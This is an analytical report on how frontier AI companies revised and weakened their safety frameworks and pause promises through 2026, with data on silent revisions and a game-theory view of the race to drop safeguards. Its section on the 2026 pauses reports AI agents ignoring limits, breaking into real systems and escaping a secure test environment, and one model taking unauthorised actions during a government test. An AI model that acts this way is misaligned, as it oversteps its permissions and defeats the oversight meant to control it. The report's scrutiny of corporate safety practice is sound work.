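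Karnofsky is right about the text, so Anthropic did not break its policy by revising it. But the company benefited from the impression that it had made a stronger commitment. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many employees joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, some of them made career decisions based on it.

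A more basic disagreement is whether one company's pause makes anyone safer. Anthropic assumes that its rivals would continue at about the same speed, while its critics reply that Anthropic helps set that speed. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into both the race to build superintelligence and the race to raise safety standards. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can raise standards without leading, though with less influence. These concessions weaken the case for never falling behind, but they don't show that a pause would slow other companies by much, and nobody has measured that effect.

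### What Anthropic added, and the later versions

Anthropic replaced the firmer promise with a commitment to give the public more information. In its risk reports, it must assess the danger that remains after its safeguards, explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger, and account for departures from what it said last time. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models.

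Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways past its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had done this, almost three months before the target date. The goals are not commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower one just because it cannot reach it.

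Outside experts with no financial interest in Anthropic must review a risk report only if it both covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or the trust decide whether a report meets both conditions. The reviewers see a nearly complete text and may publish their criticism. Reports, goals and reviews help outsiders see whether Anthropic is being careless, but none of them requires it to stop.

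Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February. The changes pull in different directions:

- **Version 3.1 (April 2026)** made it explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This adds no duty.
- **Version 3.2 (April)** let the trust request an outside review and gave it a say over who carries it out, which strengthened the check.
- **Version 3.3 (May)** revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model now has to replace scarce, world-class expertise, where before it only had to help a team significantly. But the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19, where before it had to be far worse. The first change raises the threshold and the second lowers it.
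- **Version 3.4 (July)** has the same basic structure. Anthropic still says there that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals go on, "has not yet arisen".

The definition of a highly capable model has also become more precise. By version 3.4, a model qualified if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost. It also qualified if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automated research. Anthropic warns that this is a higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. If normal progress multiplies effective compute by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in the same period. Since the duty to delay begins only with highly capable models, a company could automate a great deal of its research before that duty applies.

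### OpenAI's thresholds and its competitor clause

OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The new version calls for safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and during development too for models that reach "Critical". Until OpenAI has specified safeguards for Critical models, the rule is to "halt further development".

Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model with more than a "medium" risk. The change is less of a weakening than it sounds, because both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework considered the risk after safeguards. Under the new version, OpenAI measures what a model can do and then decides whether the safeguards are good enough, which leaves more to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, concluded that the policy was not "much of a commitment", partly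 because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

OpenAI also added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risk has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

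The last condition prevents the worst kind of spiral, in which two companies keep undercutting each other. But it also lets the least careful company determine how far the others can lower their safeguards. If three developers' safeguards scored nine, six and two out of ten, and the first two developers had this condition, both could lower their safeguards to just above two. Each step might barely raise the overall risk, since the worst model was already available, but two better-protected models would have become nearly as dangerous as the worst.

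The rewrite also removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks. The first version would have rated a model Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the revised criteria, which require a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

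A campaign that slowly misleads voters may fail these tests, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could help cause deaths on that scale. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He also put the question to OpenAI's model o3, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. Without a threshold for persuasion, no test result on it can trigger a pause.

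### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote in its first framework in May 2024 that it would pause development or deployment, or take other measures, if a model approached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Its reason, much like the one Anthropic gave a year later, was that some safeguards do little for society unless everyone has them. Google's clause is looser than OpenAI's because it sets no conditions such as public notice.

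Under its February 2025 framework, Meta would stop developing a model and restrict access to a few experts if the model would uniquely enable one of several catastrophes and Meta could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" implicitly makes this promise depend on competitors, since a model is no longer unique once a rival offers the same help. Meta also promised to protect such a model from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

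xAI promised least. In its framework of August 2025 it said that it might temporarily shut down a system if letting it run would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe. That is an emergency measure for a model already in use, and xAI did not commit itself to taking it.

No company is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce it, and Anthropic said in July 2026 that the situation had not arisen. But a clause can affect decisions without being invoked, because staff who know that a rival's release could relax the requirements have less reason to treat them as fixed.

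### The pauses of 2026

Two companies paused while they were weakening their promises to do so. Most of the pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had ignored limits or broken into real systems.

| When it became public | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff access to a model trained for very long tasks | Until OpenAI had added monitoring and user controls |
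| 8 August | OpenAI | Some internal work on its model Astra | Until each task met stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Early September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| 26 September | OpenAI | Training, for the second time | Not stated |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its next-generation model | At least six weeks |

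OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the July case, in which the model failed in ways the company had not tested for before using it internally. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports the first step on Astra.

News reports that OpenAI paused a training run in August are correct but incomplete, because OpenAI describes two separate measures. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, with no end date, while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. The safety work also takes significant resources, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring alone requires computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

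Astra was also the first test of the rule to halt development at the Critical threshold. OpenAI decided on 7 August that the model might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity, and confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI halted many tasks, but by 18 August some training and testing of Astra was running under its new security rules. OpenAI could answer that it had specified the safeguards by then, which is all the rule requires. The company wrote the standard after it had the model, judged its own compliance, and published Astra's system card less than four weeks after the first alarm.

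That judgement soon looked doubtful. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents got out of a secure test environment again in September, because the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the escape and stopped training again. But the second escape also shows that a company's own assurance that its safeguards work is worth little at the fourth step.

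In August, OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks despite commercial pressure. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen to $6.7 billion in the second quarter while its operating loss grew to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic had taken in over $11.5 billion. Some online commenters suspected that OpenAI was using safety to explain a training run that had gone badly. They had no evidence, but outsiders could not have told which explanation was true. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon, so the pause mainly affected later ones.

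Anthropic's first pause followed two incidents reported in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, said the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

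Amodei described Anthropic's delay of 30 November as proactive, not a response to any incident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. But Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to a model's release. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei describes a recent pause in releases and a limit on employees' use of a model, but gives no length for either. There were therefore probably several delays, of which the six-week one applied to training. According to both articles, Anthropic may extend the delay if its safety work has not progressed enough by January.

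Anthropic had been listed on the stock exchange for less than two weeks when it announced the six-week delay, and its shares rose about 7% when the market next opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors did not regard the delay as a disaster, which counts somewhat against the argument that a company cannot afford to pause alone. That argument was always about longer pauses, though, and a company with Anthropic's sales can absorb six weeks far more easily than six months.

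Apart from the work on Astra, both companies chose to pause and chose when to resume, rather than simply keeping an old promise. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no test or threshold that would show this. The freedom to pause protects the public only while a company's leaders want to use it, so a duty to pause matters when they don't.

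### Offers to slow down together

Both companies say the better solution is for everyone to slow down. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Altman said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by that date.

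Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In November he proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. This would slow the loop in which AI systems build better ones. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such steps a year. He also prefers pauses in training to a cap on computing power for research, because a company that can resume once its safeguards are ready has a reason to build them quickly.

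On the same day, 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Laboratories would agree on a limit and could go past it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would then rise in steps. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

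Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to the four words that actually come next in a passage, the product of those probabilities is 1/256. The fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

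Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. This objection is serious because OpenAI and Anthropic both traced their agents' break-ins partly to reinforcement learning, so a limit meant to make AI safer could encourage the kind of training that had just contributed to those break-ins.

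The companies might solve the problem of which measure to use, but the dependence on rivals is harder to fix. Suppose three companies each promise to stop if the other two do. If all three continue, none has broken its promise, because nobody's condition has been met. If two are willing to stop but the third refuses, those two may also continue without breaking their promises. And if the companies cannot verify whether their rivals have stopped, each can say in good faith that it doubts they have.

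Such offers can still be useful. A company that is more afraid of being overtaken than eager to win may accept a shared limit that it would refuse alone, and by saying so it tells lawmakers to expect less resistance. But these offers restrain nobody until someone else makes the limit take effect for every company at once and checks that they comply.

Anthropic's trial of a waiting period is a small exception. The company will wait only 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next, which would allow up to 26 steps a year, compared with four under a 90-day wait. But the wait does not depend on what OpenAI or Google does, and evaluators from METR and other organisations now work inside Anthropic, where they could notice if it skipped the wait.

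## Measurements of how often commitments are weakened or broken

Most of the changes described so far became known because a company revised a famous promise or because something went wrong. These cases show that companies weaken safeguards, but not how often. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing successive versions of safety frameworks, looking for evidence that companies kept their promises, and grading the frameworks and the companies.

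### How often revisions weaken a commitment

Zhu collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the 12 developers that have published one. Only seven had published more than one version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each commitment in the earlier version had been kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or moved to a companion document or to recommendations that do not bind the company. Zhu also recorded new commitments. This produced 710 entries, with a separate entry for each revision of a commitment.

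Companies materially changed 306 of the existing commitments. They weakened, removed or moved 230 of these, or 75%, and strengthened the rest.

The 75% is the share of changed commitments that became weaker. Of all 536 commitments in the earlier versions, about 43% became weaker, 43% stayed the same and 14% became stronger. The 75% also leaves out the 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up 48% of all material changes. That would be too generous to the companies, since a new sentence about what a company "may" do also counts as an addition.

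Most changes were weakenings in nine of the 12 pairs, and the overall share of weakenings stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. The share was 94% in OpenAI's April 2025 revision and 93% in Anthropic's version 3.0, but 38% in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision. Zhu counts mixed changes as weakenings, but the overall share is still 70% without the 54 mixed changes.

A bigger problem is that the count gives every commitment equal weight. Anthropic's promise to pause counts the same as Microsoft's promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, which Microsoft changed to every twelve. The 75% therefore describes the usual direction of change well, but it doesn't measure how much protection the public lost.

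### How much of this the companies announced

When a company revises its framework, it usually publishes some account of the changes, such as a list or a blog post. For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only this account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy has examples of all three possible answers:

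- **Announced (28 changes).** Anthropic explained at length that it was giving up its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did.
- **Partly announced (31).** Anthropic gave the schedule for its new risk reports, but did not say that it was dropping the rule that a fourfold increase in effective compute required new tests.
- **Silent (27).** Anthropic had promised to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It removed this promise without mentioning it in its account.

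The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. On the strict reading, a partly announced change counts as silent, so the rate for version 3.0 is (31 + 27) / 86, or 67%. On the lenient reading, only fully silent changes count, so the rate is 27 / 86, or 31%.

Across the eight sampled revisions for which companies published an account, the rate was 64% on the strict reading (252 of 392 changes) and 30% on the lenient one (118 of 392).

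| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
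| Meta 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

xAI has no rate because it never explained its revisions at all. A company can therefore avoid a bad score by publishing nothing, so the rate is useful only for comparing companies that publish some account.

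A longer account of a revision is not necessarily more complete. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and identified a third of the changes, while Google DeepMind used 358 words to explain its version 3.1 and identified about half. Companies that listed more separate items tended to leave less out, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

The surest way to show how a policy has changed is to publish a marked-up copy with every edit. Anthropic has done this for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Marked-up copies still take some work to interpret. The one for version 3.1 contained 15 edits, nine of which produced the five material changes. Anthropic did not explain whether two of those changes loosened or tightened the rule.

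In March 2025, Meta changed its framework without giving it a new version number. The old text covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, but the new text covered only models that exceed them. A company just behind the leaders could use that change to exempt its next model.

### Weakenings and vague announcements

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) but only 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). The rate was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. If every change were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Changes in the same revision are not independent, however, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

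OpenAI weakened its rule on fine-tuned models without flagging the change. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a narrower set of examples. In a footnote to its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if a model was below its "High" threshold, fine-tuned versions of it would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That is reasonable if the fine-tuning only changes the model's tone, but fine-tuning on biology could push a model past a threshold that the original stayed below. OpenAI listed 12 changes in the framework's changelog, but not this one. In its announcement, OpenAI described the update as bringing "stronger requirements" for reducing risks.

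Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he said it was not strictly required to do.

OpenAI disclosed its competitor clause in the same changelog, and that clause was far more likely to attract criticism than a footnote on fine-tuning. The company was therefore not necessarily hiding bad news.

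Anthropic made a more important change in October 2024, but Zhu found no mention of it in the company's account of the changes. Version 2.0 reworded the 2023 commitment to pause, so that if Anthropic could not put the required ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Until version 3.0, Anthropic still promised to pause training in some cases, but it had begun to soften its best-known promise 16 months before it openly gave up most of it.

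The gap between weakenings and strengthenings almost disappears on the lenient reading, under which companies left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts. But they described weakenings more vaguely. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it would review its framework when it was halving the frequency. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" the definitions of its thresholds, but in one of them it had replaced a suggested doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates".

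Zhu does not infer intent from this pattern and suggests that the people who write changelogs may simply promote what they have added. That is plausible, but either way, readers who rely on the companies' accounts will get too favourable an impression of how the rules are changing.

### How reliable the coding is

Anthropic's language model, Claude, made the first pass through all 710 entries. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and a sample of the rest. No other person coded the material independently. The later checks also used only Claude models, so Claude models were used to assess the policies of their own developer and its rivals. There is no sign that this biased the results, but a check by other people, or at least by another company's model, would be more convincing.

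The checks support the finding that most changes weakened commitments better than the finding about unannounced changes. Two further Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries, and Zhu measured their agreement with the final codes on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.92 on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but only about 0.6 on how well the company had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. In the same sample, 85% of the changes were weakenings by Zhu's codes and 77% or 78% by the models' codes, so the overall figure of 75% may be a few points too high.

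The lenient rate is the least stable number in the study. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the entries on which repeated runs of the model disagreed, mostly because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. These results suggest that companies fail to identify most material changes clearly, but the share they omit completely is uncertain.

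Zhu also has no comparable figures from other industries, and banks or drug companies may revise their voluntary standards in much the same way. There is no sign yet that California's requirement to justify revisions, which took effect in January 2026, has helped. The strict rate rose from 60% to 67%, though these figures are based on three revisions before that date and five after.

### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

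A company can also leave a promise unchanged but not carry it out. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 items (30 for each company) and agreed on 76% of them. The whole group settled the rest.

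The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The average in the paper's table is 23% because Palantir, a data analysis company, has a perfect score there but zero in the text.) According to the text, Anthropic was the only company that documented a programme against insider threats. The following May, it narrowed the security standard that covered those threats.

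A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little published evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Secrecy is also easier to justify for the security of model weights than for most other subjects, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. The score for weights may therefore reflect discretion as much as neglect. Wang and colleagues respond that at least one company had published enough to get credit on each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without endangering their security.

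Missing public evidence is more informative for the second-lowest safety score, the 34% for rewarding outsiders who report faults. Companies have good reason to publicise these reward programmes, because outsiders won't send reports to a programme they haven't heard of. Eight companies scored zero, which is a fairly good sign that they had no such programme for their AI systems.

A high score can be misleading too. The companies averaged 92% on watermarks and other marks of origin, but half of them got full credit because they made no audio or image models. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although its end-to-end encryption prevents it from detecting some abuse.

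The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have done more, but they also publish far more about their models, which raises scores under this method. Wang and colleagues scored the companies at only one point in time, so their results cannot show whether companies were getting better or worse at keeping their promises.

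### How firm the frameworks were to begin with

Weakening a framework matters less if the original required little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of the same 12 developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave more credit for commitments worded "we will" than for those worded "we may". Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

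These scores are low, but the standard is deliberately demanding, since AI companies have had a few years to develop practices that airlines developed over decades. A better comparison is with the companies' own frameworks. A framework that combined the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the weakness is therefore a choice, although a company far from building a dangerous model can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on those promises.

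The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a developer from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and xAI's revision shows how much a change of verb can do. In its draft of February 2025, xAI mostly described what it "would" do. In the version of August 2025 it wrote "may" throughout:

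| Subject | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of safeguards by outside experts | A commitment to such tests | No commitment; xAI "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications |
| Notifying law enforcement | Immediately | "We may notify" |

After this change, xAI could skip either step without departing from its framework. The company could fairly say that the February document was a draft and was meant to change. But xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, which xAI dropped weeks later. The timing is suspicious, but it does not show why xAI dropped them.

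Zhu counted 17 weakenings, 10 strengthenings and seven additions in the same revision. This confirmation is not fully independent, because Zhu used some of Stelling and colleagues' examples to set the standard for coding.

The two studies reach different but compatible conclusions about Anthropic's version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues present it as an example of a more transparent revision, because Anthropic gave extensive reasons for its main decision, which was to drop its promise to pause. But Anthropic did not list most of the smaller changes that came with that decision, and by Zhu's strict measure it failed to identify two thirds of the changes. Readers can judge a company's reasons from an explanation, but they need a list to find out what else it changed.

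### The Future of Life Institute's grades

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including test results, news reports and answers to a survey that five of the companies returned. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades to get each company's overall grade.

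Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The panel found that four leading companies had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, and reviewers spoke of a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected to provisions that make safeguards depend on what competitors do.

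Yet the grades hardly reflect this criticism. Anthropic still received the best grade of the nine companies for its safety framework, a B-, and its overall grade stayed at C+, unchanged from the previous edition, which came out before version 3.0. The panel grades companies on everything they do in an area, so a detailed framework can make up for a weaker promise. Because a company can backtrack without its letter grade changing, the reviewers' comments are a better place to look for backtracking.

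The institute also has a cause to promote. Companies get credit on one of its indicators for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and on another for answering the institute's own survey. The panel includes founders of advocacy groups, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. These are good reasons not to read much into small differences between companies' grades. They matter less for the judgement on pauses, because anyone can check it against the companies' published texts.

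### Causes and conduct

None of the four studies measured whether commercial pressure caused the changes. A company might loosen a rule because a rival is ahead, because the rule was badly designed, or because its lawyers fear liability. Zhu would record the same weakening in all three cases. Fear of liability has probably grown, since California can now fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, and writing "may" instead of "will" reduces that risk.

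Researchers could use the same data for a better test of whether competition drives revisions. They would check whether companies loosen rules that are about to constrain their next product more often than other rules, and whether they do so more often when a rival has just moved ahead. This would require matching each changed commitment with the company's unreleased models and its rivals' launches. However, the data include only 12 pairs of versions from seven companies, and most of the information about unreleased models is private.

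The studies also cannot show whether companies changed their practices when they changed their written commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card while that promise was still in force. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in 2026 after loosening their written promises to do so. A company may also have tested every fine-tuned model before it dropped the rule requiring this, and continued afterwards. Checking would require comparing its internal test records from before and after the revision, which no outside researcher has yet been able to do.

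## What drove the changes

Five explanations fit most of the cases since 2019 in which AI companies weakened safeguards: a rival released something, the company wanted more users or revenue, a government customer or the political climate changed, the safeguard turned out to be badly designed, or one firm could not afford it or build it alone. Several can apply to the same change, but each would leave different evidence.

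| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's release | Internal messages name the rival; the company repeatedly loosens rules soon after rivals' launches | It loosens rules just as often when it is far ahead |
| Growth in users or revenue | The change follows complaints or trials with users; paying customers get the exemption | Customers never notice the safeguard |
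| Government customer or political climate | The change covers only some customers, or follows contract talks or an election | The company makes the same change for everyone, at a politically quiet time |
| Bad design | The company publishes error rates and repairs the faulty part | It removes the whole safeguard and gives no figures |
| Too costly or impossible for one firm | Engineers' estimates; the company supports a rule that would bind everyone | It opposes the safeguard even as a common rule |

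Rivalry and growth are the hardest motives to separate, because a company that drops an unpopular filter may want to win new customers or to keep existing ones from leaving. Knowing whether the company would keep the safeguard if every competitor had to keep it too would help distinguish them. In 2023, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users what they would do if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. A comparison would also require asking what they would do if every rival watermarked its text.

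### The cases by cause

Each grade in this table applies to the explanation in its row, not to commercial pressure in general. Anthropic's pause promise appears twice because the company gave both explanations.

| Explanation | Stated by the company | Documented from inside | Inferred from timing or interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's release or progress | Anthropic's pause promise, 2026; competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2025 | Google's release standards, 2023; GPT-4o's testing time, 2024; OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | DALL·E 2's waiting list, 2022 |
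| Growth in users or revenue | GPT-3's application review, 2023; Bing's conversation caps, 2023; visible marks on Google's images, 2025 | Microsoft's responsible AI team, 2023; GPT-4o's flattery, 2025; Grok's sexual images, 2025–26 | GPT-3's waiting list, 2021; Llama 2's open weights, 2023 |
| Government customer or political climate | Military bans at OpenAI and Meta, 2024; Google's weapons pledge, 2025 | Most of Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon, 2025 | OpenAI's rules on political topics, 2025; its Pentagon contract, 2026 |
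| Bad design | Stable Diffusion's image filter, 2022; Anthropic's test interval, 2024; OpenAI's image rules, 2025 | None | None |
| Too costly or impossible for one firm | Anthropic's pause promise, 2026 | OpenAI's 20% computing pledge, 2023–24 | Anthropic's standard on theft by insiders, 2025 |

The cause seems to depend on the kind of safeguard. The best-documented reason for shorter tests and weaker promises to pause is pressure from rivals. For wider access and looser content rules it is pressure from customers, and for the end of military bans it is pressure from governments. The table covers only cases that attracted attention, so the number in each row means little. OpenAI appears in much of the middle column partly because so many of its former employees have spoken to journalists. People rarely leak memos about badly calibrated filters, so the empty cell for bad design is not evidence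 that companies invented that reason.

Competition can also affect how a company applies a rule it hasn't changed. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. The conflict was more visible at xAI, which in August 2025 barred itself from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

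Gallagher, of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also recalls a forecast from July 2024. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's once the policies became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate limits on returns. Anthropic dropped its main promise 19 months later. A forecast is stronger evidence than an explanation made afterwards, but almost any of the five causes could make a policy inconvenient, so the outcome doesn't by itself show that investors and suppliers were responsible.

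### The race as a small game

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes that competition among AI firms "is driving a race to the bottom". The argument doesn't assume that anyone is reckless. Suppose two labs each decide whether to keep a safeguard, and the numbers are their profits.

| | Lab B keeps it | Lab B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A keeps it** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2, B gets 7 |
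| **Lab A drops it** | A gets 7, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If company B keeps the safeguard, company A gets a payoff of 7 by dropping it and 5 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 3 by dropping it and 2 by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both drop it and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

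A penalty of 3 for dropping the safeguard reverses the result. A lab that drops it alone gets 4, less than the 5 it would get if both kept it. If both drop it, each gets 0, less than the 2 it could get by keeping it. Any penalty above 2 would be enough. The labs could instead agree to keep the safeguard, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust law may deter them.

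A lab may keep a cheap safeguard even without a penalty for dropping it or an agreement to keep it. Suppose a lab gets only 4.8 if it drops the safeguard alone, because doing so saves little and puts off some customers, and still gets 4 if it keeps the safeguard alone. Keeping it is then better whether the rival keeps it (5 against 4.8) or drops it (4 against 3).

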